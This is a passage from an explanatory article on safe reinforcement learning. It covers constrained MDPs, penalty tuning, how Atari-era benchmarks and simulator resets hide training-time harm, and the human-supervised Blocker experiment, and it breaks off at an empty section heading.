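# Why safe reinforcement learning lags standard model-free methods: the cost of experiments and the difficulty of measuring safety

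## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves at a task by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat leading human players at Go and StarCraft, and to control robots. Most of that work took place in simulators, which are programs that imitate an environment so that actions have no real consequences. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that also requires the system to keep harm within a limit during training, after it, or both. Several researchers who work on it describe it as less developed than the rest of the field. One explanation is that its experiments are expensive or dangerous, and that safety is harder to measure than a game score.

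### A robot, a room and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. This simple example is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary.

The state is a complete description of the room at one moment, giving the positions of the robot, the box and the vase. An action is a move the robot can make, such as one step to the left. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the robot delivers the box or runs out of time. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the numbers inside it. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines the goal as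 the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since both the room and the policy may be partly random.

At the start the robot knows nothing about the room, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. A common method is for the robot to take a random action some fraction of the time and the best action it knows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues point out that such methods make no attempt to avoid danger. When the robot acts randomly, it is as likely to step into the vase as onto bare floor.

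A model-free method improves the policy from tried actions and their rewards, without learning how the room works. The robot never predicts that a push will topple a vase. Training only makes it less likely to repeat actions that led to low total reward. A model-based method does learn to predict the room, and can test an action against the prediction before taking it. A model-free robot therefore learns to avoid collisions by colliding, typically many times. In a simulator, those collisions use only computing time.

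### Why a penalty is hard to set in advance

If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The obvious fix is to subtract points for breaking the vase, but it is hard to choose how many. Suppose the robot earns 20 points for delivering the box, minus one for each step it takes, and zero if it never delivers the box.

| Behaviour | Steps | Reward | Vases broken per episode |
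|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Around the vase | 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Standing still | – | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty below about 4.2 points per vase, going straight through still scores best, so training produces a robot that smashes the vase every time. With a penalty above 200, even a one-in-twenty risk of breaking the vase outweighs the delivery, and standing still scores best. Any penalty in between produces a careful robot. That range is wide, but a designer can calculate it only from the numbers in the table, which nobody has before training. In some rooms the range doesn't exist. If the way round takes 18 steps and the robot hits the vase one time in five, no penalty produces a careful robot, because below 14 it goes straight through and above 14 it stands still.

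Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty and check it before training. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the system from learning anything.

Experiments have found tasks where no penalty weight gives both good performance and little damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, a grid game in which the player builds or removes patterns of living cells while fragile neutral patterns grow nearby. The game tests whether a trained system leaves the neutral patterns alone. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a sweep over penalty weights in this game. On the removal task, small weights hardly changed anything, while weights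 above roughly 0.35 cut the damage to near zero but made performance collapse. The trade-off was more gradual on the building task.

The alternative is to specify the acceptable outcome and adjust the penalty during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated safety tasks, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. If the designer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, the fine can be raised during training until the car meets that rate.

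The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) It keeps two signals apart: the reward r, and a cost c that records unsafe events. In the room, c is 1 at the step when the vase breaks and 0 at every other step. The problem is then:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] over all policies, subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

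Here E is the average over episodes, T is the last step of an episode, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. Setting d = 0.05 allows, on average, one broken vase in twenty episodes. With that limit, the solution in the first room is to go around the vase.

Lagrangian methods are a common way of solving this. They train the policy on a combined score,

total reward − λ × (total cost − d),

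and adjust the weight λ as training proceeds. While the average cost exceeds d, λ rises; when the cost is under d, λ falls, though never below zero. In the first room λ would climb past 4.2, the robot would switch to the longer route, the cost would drop to 0.05, and λ would settle. In the rearranged room, with a limit of one vase in five episodes, λ would hover around 14 while the robot swung between smashing the vase and standing still.

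The formulation constrains an average, but some requirements have to hold at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single lapse is irreversible, however good the average. Somebody also has to write the cost function, and one that counts only broken vases misses scratched walls and shorted sockets. Critics have objected that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour into the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that a system can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards, and conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next.

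### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

The Lagrangian robot eventually learns to avoid breaking vases, but it breaks many during training. Whether that matters depends on which kind of safety the user needs. Training produces a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. What Zhao and colleagues call safety after convergence requires only the last policy to be safe, while safety during training requires every policy to be safe. Meeting the stricter condition takes either a lot of prior knowledge about the environment or a slow expansion from a policy already known to be safe, and both restrict what the system can try.

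*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) described the stricter condition, safety during training, as still an open problem, even though much recent work had produced policies that were safe after training. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment that shows the difference. Its model-based method trained a simulated running robot under a speed limit, and the robot broke the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes. Model-free methods broke it far more often during training, regardless of how safe their final policies were. On a harder car-racing task with camera images, the model-based method also had violations, but fewer than the model-free methods.

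In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) still write that methods with safety proofs often fail to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep training safe. Their method narrows this gap. It starts with a cautious policy, prepared from old data or a simulator, and switches to that policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost would reach the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every training episode then stays within the cost limit, and they also ran the method on physical hardware. The proof assumes that a safe cautious policy exists from the start, which is a modest assumption for a robot in a room, since it can stand still, but a stronger one for a car in traffic.

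The opposite failure also occurs, because safe training can produce an unsafe policy. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, some of them with a monitor that checked each action and replaced the dangerous ones. One task was to dock a simulated spacecraft in two dimensions without exceeding speed limits. In one set-up, agents trained with the monitor docked successfully in 92% of tests with it on but only 34% with it off, because they had come to rely on its corrections. But on a simple pendulum the monitor made no difference at test time, and in three-dimensional docking, agents that lost points for each intervention did as well without the monitor (92%) as with it (89%). Across all the experiments, though, the most effective way to get a good final policy was to train without a monitor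 and only penalize violations, which allows unsafe behavior during training.

Published comparisons mostly evaluate the finished policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) criticizes the field's benchmarks for this, and adds that even the average cost over all of training can hide whether violations were scattered or came in long unbroken stretches.

### The claim and its four parts

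The case for a lag rests mainly on three statements by researchers in the field. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that simulators, where agents can misbehave without consequence, had enabled most of the successes of reinforcement learning. Gu, Yang and colleagues wrote in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the study of safe algorithms is "still in the early stages", although safe control in engineering has a long history. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues observed in *CRAX* (2026) that running simulations on graphics chips had sped up reinforcement learning in general but not yet safe reinforcement learning, a gap their benchmark is meant to close.

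These statements separately describe where the successes came from, how mature the methods are, and how fast the tools run. None of them is the full claim, which is a causal explanation with four parts that can each be true or false.

**Trials are expensive**, and research of this kind needs many of them. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to tuning each method fairly, testing it in several environments, removing its components one at a time, and repeating every run with different random numbers because results vary by chance. Simulated trials require paid computing time. Trials on a physical machine also require repairs and staff, and Hamilton and colleagues call such training "prohibitively expensive". But a robot arm is just as expensive for researchers who ignore safety, so these costs can explain a lag in safety work only if that work needs physical trials more often or has slower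 simulators.

**Trials can cause harm.** An agent exploring an Atari game loses some points, while a robot helicopter may crash. Amodei and colleagues drew this contrast in 2016, and it is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much it explains the lag, because much of safe reinforcement learning research is done in simulators, where failures cause no physical damage. The risk of harm makes it harder to confirm that a method works in the real world, but it is a much smaller obstacle to inventing one.

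**Safety is hard to measure.** A game provides a score, but someone has to decide what counts as damage. SafeLife, for instance, compares the board after an episode with how it would have looked if the player had done nothing. Because the cells keep changing by themselves, the comparison needs 1,000 successive states from each version and a formula for the distance between the two sets. Wainwright and Eckersley call the formula somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that comparing against inaction can mislead in training. For example, a car that has learned to disturb as little as possible might stop steering. Tests can also miss rare failures, since a robot that breaks one vase in 10,000 episodes will usually break none in 100.

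**Researchers therefore choose other problems.** This part of the claim is about people's motives and has the least evidence. In 2019 Wainwright and Eckersley saw the frontier of capabilities research as mostly separate from safety, except where a safety problem stopped a system from doing its task at all. That fits the claim, but also other explanations. Amodei and colleagues suggested that some safety problems had received little study because they arise mainly in complex environments with capable agents, which had only begun to appear.

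"Lag" can mean that safe reinforcement learning has fewer papers, weaker tools and results, or less use in practice, and the evidence for each differs. The claim about fewer papers was already doubtful in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five AI safety problems they discussed. There is better evidence that its results are weaker. When Hamilton and colleagues re-ran published comparisons from the original code, they found that some researchers had given their safe methods easier starting positions or more careful tuning than the standard methods. Once those differences were corrected, almost all of the reported improvement disappeared.

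Gu and colleagues find that most applications of reinforcement learning are simulations that don't consider safety, and that they are a long way from real-world use. Low uptake of safe reinforcement learning is hard to interpret, though, because a project may be quite safe without it. Amodei and colleagues note that engineers who use reinforcement learning on a real machine can often program the protection by hand, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground.

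## Atari games: how harmless failure shaped the standard methods

Much of modern model-free reinforcement learning was developed on old video games. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned dozens of them into a test for learning programs. Its free software imitates the console on an ordinary computer. It gives the agent the screen image, accepts one of 18 joystick actions, and tracks the score. The reward at each step is typically the change in score, and an episode is one game.

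The arrangement suited researchers. Games companies had designed the tasks, so nobody could suspect an experimenter of inventing tasks to favor a method. The test was repeatable because the console had no source of randomness, so the same joystick moves always led to the same result. It was also fast, since the software could produce up to 6,000 frames per second, compared with the console's 60.

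Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk, an agent that essentially refused to play scored higher than the agents that learned, because it lost no points. This is similar to the robot that stands still to avoid a penalty.

### DQN, A3C and PPO

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. For each joystick action, a neural network estimates Q, the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move the agent compares its estimate with a target,

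r + γ × (the highest Q on the next screen),

where r is the reward it just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent estimated 5 for moving left, then scored 1 point and reached a screen where its best estimate is again 5. With γ = 0.99 the target is 5.95, so training raises the estimate for moving left. The agent also stores its recent experience and trains on random samples of it, since consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently.

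The agent starts by moving entirely at random. The share of random moves falls to 10% over the first million frames and stays there, so even a skilled agent keeps making random moves until training ends. The 2013 version played seven games, beat all earlier learning methods on six of them, and beat a human expert on three.

A 2015 version played 49 games, for 200 million frames each. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) puts this at about 38 days of continuous play per game (38.6 days at 60 frames per second). All 49 games together come to 9.8 billion frames, or roughly 5.2 years of play.

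Some of DQN's design choices make sense only where losses are harmless. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would work in every game. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. A robot trained this way would receive the same penalty for a scratch as for a collision. The 2015 version also ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, which could teach it to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues advised against this because it used information specific to certain games and because some evidence showed it could hurt performance. Their advice is reasonable for a test of general learning ability, but following it removes the closest thing Atari has to a harm signal.

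*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) then ran 16 agents in parallel, each with its own copy of the game and all updating one shared network. At any moment the agents were in different situations, so their combined experience was varied enough to learn from without a store of old data. The best version, A3C, learned 12.5 times as fast with 16 agents as with one. Over 57 games it reached a median of 117% of a human tester's score after four days on ordinary processors, compared with 48% for DQN after eight days on a graphics chip. In a variant called A2C, the agents update the network together rather than at separate times.

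A3C discards experience that DQN would have stored and reused. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2016 that adding this reuse to A3C could make it much more data-efficient, especially where acting in the environment takes more time or computation than updating the network. Acting in Atari games took little of either, so the waste hardly mattered.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also used parallel copies, eight for Atari and up to 128 for simulated humanoid robots. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) added a limit on how much the training objective rewards the policy for changing in one update. If the old policy chose a good action 20% of the time, the objective gives no further reward for raising that above 24%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, PPO scored 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without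 it. The limit keeps learning stable but doesn't prevent the agent from taking dangerous actions.

### What only a simulator permits

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) describes several things an experimenter can do in a simulator that are impossible, or at least costly, with a physical machine.

An experimenter can gather data faster by running many copies of an Atari game in parallel, but an engineer with one water treatment plant cannot copy the plant. A company that owns many similar machines can gather data in parallel to some extent, but it pays for each machine and for any damage the machines cause.

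The agent can also return to a chosen state. The Arcade Learning Environment has always had commands to save and restore a game's state. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) used saved points from human play as starting positions in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the hardest games, where random moves rarely find any reward. The agent in *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of promising situations, returns to one by restoring the simulator, and explores from there. A person can carry a fallen robot back to its starting position, but that takes time and doesn't repair any damage from the fall.

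A simulator also lets the agent try several actions from the same situation, or repeat one action, before choosing a move. Bellemare and colleagues tested a search program that played out possible futures in the emulator before each real move. It scored 290,700 in Asterix, where the best of their learning agents scored 987. This kind of search isn't possible with a real car, because a driver who brakes late cannot go back to the same situation and brake early.

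Finally, the experimenter can discard a failed run, along with its score and everything the agent did to get it. In a real plant, damage from a failed run would still be there when the next one began.

### Solving a simulator, or using it as a stand-in

Vandergrift and colleagues argue that researchers use simulators for two purposes and often don't make clear which one they mean. Some want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the best possible Go player. Others use it as a cheap stand-in for deployment. In deployment, an agent has to learn in a single environment that nobody can copy or reset, and the rewards it earns while learning count. Parallel copies and resets are therefore legitimate when the goal is to solve the simulator, but they make an experiment unrepresentative of deployment when the simulator is a stand-in.

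Vandergrift and colleagues trace the confusion partly to Atari. A2C depended on parallel copies of the game, although its stated aim was a better general learning agent, and PPO and many later methods built on it. When Go-Explore added resets, some researchers called it cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues think no one would have objected if the stated goal had been to solve Atari. Dreamer, which learned to play Minecraft, is a more recent example. Its developers suggested that its abilities could help robots learn in the real world, but it trained on 64 copies of the game.

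Their paper is mostly about reward rather than safety. Still, each of the four habits they criticize also hides harm done during training.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduces PQN, a simpler relative of DQN that learns from parallel copies of a game, and lists the number of copies among its main settings, next to the learning rate. Vandergrift and colleagues ran PQN on a reduced version of Asterix with 128 copies and then with one, using 30 seeds. With one copy it was much slower. Its performance also fell when they left the other settings unchanged, because each update used far less data. To correct this, they had to collect 4,096 steps from the single copy before every update. Their graph counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step. This is a fair measure of speed, but it would be a badly misleading measure of safety because 128 agents could crash within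 one step.

They also make the opposite complaint, that people who really are solving a simulator use too few of its advantages, and they illustrate it with an experiment on resets. They trained PPO on MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. In one version, every 500 steps, they started the next episode from a random position near the goal. After two million steps they stopped the resets and trained for two million more. The policy trained with resets was clearly better than the one trained without them, and it stayed better after the resets stopped. But somebody would have to put a real car near the top of the hill each time, and a training curve does not include the expense or risk of doing so. Resets also make every accident reversible, so a simulated robot that falls down the stairs is back at the top, undamaged, one step later.

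Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, has 25 settings. In a hypothetical example, a researcher applying it to a new game would typically try several values of each important setting, running each trial in a fresh copy of the game for a million steps. The researcher would then start again with the best values, and the result would not include any of the failed attempts.

The example of the robot and the vase shows how much this can leave out. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings, with one training run each. The run with the best final policy breaks 300 vases during training, and the other 19 break an average of 900 each. A second method works without tuning, but breaks 1,000 vases in its only run.

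| Method | Training runs | Vases broken in the reported run | Vases broken in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 20 | 300 | 17,400 |
| Untuned | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The tuned method looks more than three times as safe in print, but in a real room it would have broken 17 times as many vases, and the published figure counts less than 2% of them. A method therefore gets no credit in standard reporting for working at the first attempt, although a user with one expensive machine may need exactly that.

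Published work contains examples of such selection. For their graphs of learning speed, Mnih and colleagues trained each of the 2016 methods 50 times with different learning rates and averaged the best five runs. They also published the scores of all 50 runs on five games to show that A3C was not very sensitive to the learning rate. Those scores show how often training failed to reach a good result, but not what the agents did during training.

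The fourth habit is to evaluate a frozen policy. Every so often the researcher pauses learning, switches off random exploration, and measures how well the current policy plays in a fresh copy of the game. Vandergrift and colleagues compared these scores with the reward the agent earned while learning. They used DQN on a reduced version of Breakout and another common method, soft actor-critic, on a simulated running robot. The frozen policies scored higher and had smoother curves. They acknowledge that the gap was modest but expect it to be much larger where a single exploratory action can ruin an episode. Their example is an agent that learns to dose chemicals in a water treatment plant. An exploratory dose may damage the plant even if the frozen policy would never choose it.

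Keeping only the best policy hides even more. In another of their experiments, PPO's performance collapsed during 50 million steps of training, but a saved copy of its best policy kept its high score. That copy is enough for someone who only wants a good player, but an operator whose plant depended on the agent while it was learning would have suffered the collapse.

Machado and colleagues had already made this criticism in 2017, objecting that evaluating the best policy, as the 2015 DQN experiments had done, concealed unstable learning. They proposed reporting the average score of the last episodes played during training. The choice of measure can also change which method wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and with ACER, a method that reuses old experience, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when the measure was average reward over all of training, but ACER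 won 28 and PPO 19 when it was average reward over the last 100 episodes.

Better reporting of reward would still not show whether an agent is safe. An Atari score doesn't record unsafe behavior separately, so an agent that reaches 1,000 points recklessly looks the same as one that gets there carefully. Researchers who wanted to study accidents in these games had to decide what counted as one, as they did in a later experiment with human supervisors.

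### The case for fast feedback

The field had good reason to favor fast experiments. Many ideas fail, and a researcher who can test an idea in a day will find the good ones sooner than one who has to wait a month. Vandergrift and colleagues themselves point out that restricting an experiment to one copy of the environment, with realistic limits, can make it very slow. PPO was developed using parallel simulation, and other researchers have since run it on physical robots with a single environment.

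For some problems, the simulator is the real task. A program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices harms nobody when it fails, and its answer is just as useful however many attempts it took. The same is true of board games and much computer-aided design. Vandergrift and colleagues consider it acceptable to exploit a simulator as long as researchers state their goal and keep to the restrictions that follow from it.

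The remaining argument is that researchers can close the gaps later. *Go-Explore* defends its resets by arguing that when only the final policy matters, it makes sense to find a solution first and make it robust afterwards. For settings without resets, it proposes training a policy to return to a chosen situation. *First return, then explore* (2020) includes such a policy as an alternative to restoring the simulator.

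Atari research has closed at least one gap like this. Because the games were fully predictable, a simple program called the Brute could do well by memorizing sequences of moves. In one comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then changed the software to repeat the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

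That repair worked because it needed only a change to the software, and the methods worth keeping still worked afterward. Postponing safety is similarly reasonable when only the finished policy has to be safe, since a simulated agent can fail any number of times during training without harm. It is less reasonable when training itself must be safe, because a method that needs 38 days of play, many parallel copies and a search over settings cannot easily do without them once failures matter. The published record is also little help in choosing a safer method, because it consists mostly of scores. Finding out how often a method failed during training usually requires running it again, and Machado and colleagues found that the amount of computation required already discouraged researchers from re-running each other's methods.

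## Atari with a human supervisor: the labour needed to prevent every catastrophe

Four researchers at Oxford and Stanford had a person supervise an Atari agent during training and step in to prevent every accident. Their paper, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), gives the clearest early estimate of how much human work this takes. Nothing in an Atari game can do real harm, so all the labour they measured came from requiring zero accidents.

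In this work, an action is catastrophic if the supervisor considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. This is stricter than a cost limit, which tolerates some accidents on average.

### Why a model-free agent needs bad experience

A model-free agent can learn to avoid a harmful action only by trying that action or a similar one. A large penalty doesn't change this, because the agent has to receive the penalty before it can learn from it. Its neural network may generalize, so a robot that breaks one vase may learn to avoid breaking others, but it still has to break the first one. Saunders and colleagues conclude that a model-free agent with no prior knowledge cannot learn a dangerous task without causing at least one catastrophe.

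Part of the difficulty applies to any learning agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about agents that explore enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so every possible event, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible.

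The agent therefore needs knowledge from somewhere else. It could practise in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. It could start by imitating a human, but it may act dangerously wherever its policy differs from the human's, and further reinforcement learning can introduce new catastrophes. A model-based agent might predict a catastrophe without causing one, as chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has been exposed to. Saunders and colleagues tested the remaining option, which is to have a person watch the agent and step in.

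### The experiment

At each step the supervisor saw the screen and the action the agent had chosen. The supervisor let safe actions through to the game and replaced catastrophic ones with safe actions, and the agent received a penalty each time an action was replaced. Two of the researchers did this work for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so they could keep up.

The computer recorded every situation, the chosen action, and whether the human had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and used these records to train a neural network classifier, called the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have blocked it. They set a low threshold for blocking, accepting some false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker then replaced the human, and training continued at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

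The team stipulated one kind of catastrophe for each game.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Without supervision | With the human, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 deaths per frame) | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

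The blocking did not seem to make the games harder to learn. Agents under supervision improved faster and ended with better scores than agents that only received penalties.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on: a Double DQN agent (a variant of DQN), A3C agents with different settings, and an agent that the researchers had trained to enter the forbidden zone. A laboratory that wants to compare many methods on one task may therefore need to collect human supervision only once.

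The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but it still means one death per 10,000 frames, or about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames. The causes of death were more varied than in the other games, and the Blocker missed some situations unlike those in its training data. Human labelling errors also contributed. With an earlier version of the Blocker, the death rate was 0.002 per frame. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and retraining reduced the rate to 0.0001.

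Even the two clean results came under favourable conditions. The supervisor could avert each catastrophe at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up just before it reached the forbidden zone. Preventing the loss of a point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The catastrophes also occurred from the start of each game, while the human was still watching.

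### Why a penalty alone did not work

The researchers compared this scheme with a less demanding one. After the same period of human supervision, a second group of agents still received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, catastrophes became rarer but never stopped, even though the penalty was larger than all the reward an agent could collect in an episode.

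In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on newer data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this happens in DQN. Once the agent has learned to avoid a danger, its new experience contains no examples of that danger, and the old examples eventually drop out of the store of experience it trains on. With no examples to keep it low, the network's estimate of the dangerous action's value can drift upwards until the agent tries the action again, receives the penalty, and starts the cycle over. A3C has no such store, so it has even less protection against forgetting.

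Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game simple enough to solve by hand. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over either edge. The correct policy is to climb when low and step back when close to the top edge. DQN quickly found a good policy, but with more training it began moving right everywhere, because reward increases in that direction all the way to the edge.

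To test the explanation in Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a blocked agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone. This count shows roughly how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without the blocking. The attempts had two possible causes: the agent chose its actions partly at random, and it was still learning. The researchers switched each of these off in turn.

| Choice of actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
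|---|---|---|
| Partly random | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly random | No | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 (0) |

The rate of attempted catastrophes rose when only the randomness was removed. Stopping only the learning cut attempts by three-quarters, and doing both eliminated them. While the agent was still learning, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even long after it had mastered the game.

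The last row also shows that testing a frozen policy without random exploration can be misleading. The agent would have appeared perfectly safe in such a test, but it kept attempting catastrophes whenever training resumed.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy called intrinsic fear. A second network learns from a permanent store of dangerous situations to predict the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. Training then subtracts a multiple of that probability from DQN's target. In the hill game, every agent with this addition stopped dying within 14 attempts. In the Atari game Seaquest, it raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before. The second network learns from catastrophes that have already happened, so it can prevent repeats but not the first accident.

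### Counting the hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

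The value of ρ was so low because a beginner kept steering into the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game:

| Agent | t (seconds) | ρ | N | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
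| Already careful | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | about 110 days |
| Already careful, with the fastest possible supervisor | 0.1 | 100,000 | 120 | about 14 days |

The 110 days assume uninterrupted work, so teaching a classifier to recognize the bottom of a screen would take more than 330 eight-hour shifts. Faster supervisors could shorten this only to a limit, because Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation.

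A safer agent takes more human time to supervise, because the classifier learns from attempted catastrophes and a careful agent rarely attempts one. The supervisor still can't leave, since even one attempt in 100,000 observations is too many when the target is zero catastrophes. More efficient learning methods can make this worse, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid danger also stops producing examples sooner. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest training an agent to seek out catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. If one observation in ten were an attempted catastrophe, the Pong classifier would have its 120 examples after 16 minutes.

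A different problem arises when the agent reaches some dangers only after long training. Suppose that walking off a ledge in Montezuma's Revenge counts as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the learning methods of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, judging every frame would take two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their scheme would not scale to other Atari games, let alone more varied ones such as Minecraft.

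These figures extrapolate from one easy game, and they could be wrong in either direction. Road Runner suggests that N grows quickly when catastrophes are varied, whereas learning methods that need fewer frames would shorten the wait in Montezuma's Revenge. The classifier certainly saved work where it was reliable. A shorter version of the paper, published by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), puts the labelling for Space Invaders at 4 hours for about 40,000 frames, compared with 125 hours to supervise the whole of training. (The second figure seems to assume that a person judges only one frame in four, which is how often the agent chose an action. Judging all 5 million frames at the same speed would take 500 hours.)

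In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the paper's first author said that in many settings the human may never be able to hand over supervision completely. If the agent meets new situations late in training, either a person has to watch throughout or the system has to detect those situations and call the person back, without ever missing a new danger.

### Asking for help less often

Later researchers tried to use less of the human's time. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a classifier of this kind with model-based learning. In simple grid worlds, the resulting agents reached fewer catastrophic states than standard model-free agents.

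In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation could, even in principle, come to need almost no help. In the worst case, the agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is learnable in harmless settings, and if advice for one situation also works in similar ones, the rate of asking can fall towards zero while the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor.

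The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn high reward, but these agents' need for help may fade slowly. Over T steps, the guaranteed limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

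### Human supervisors in robot training

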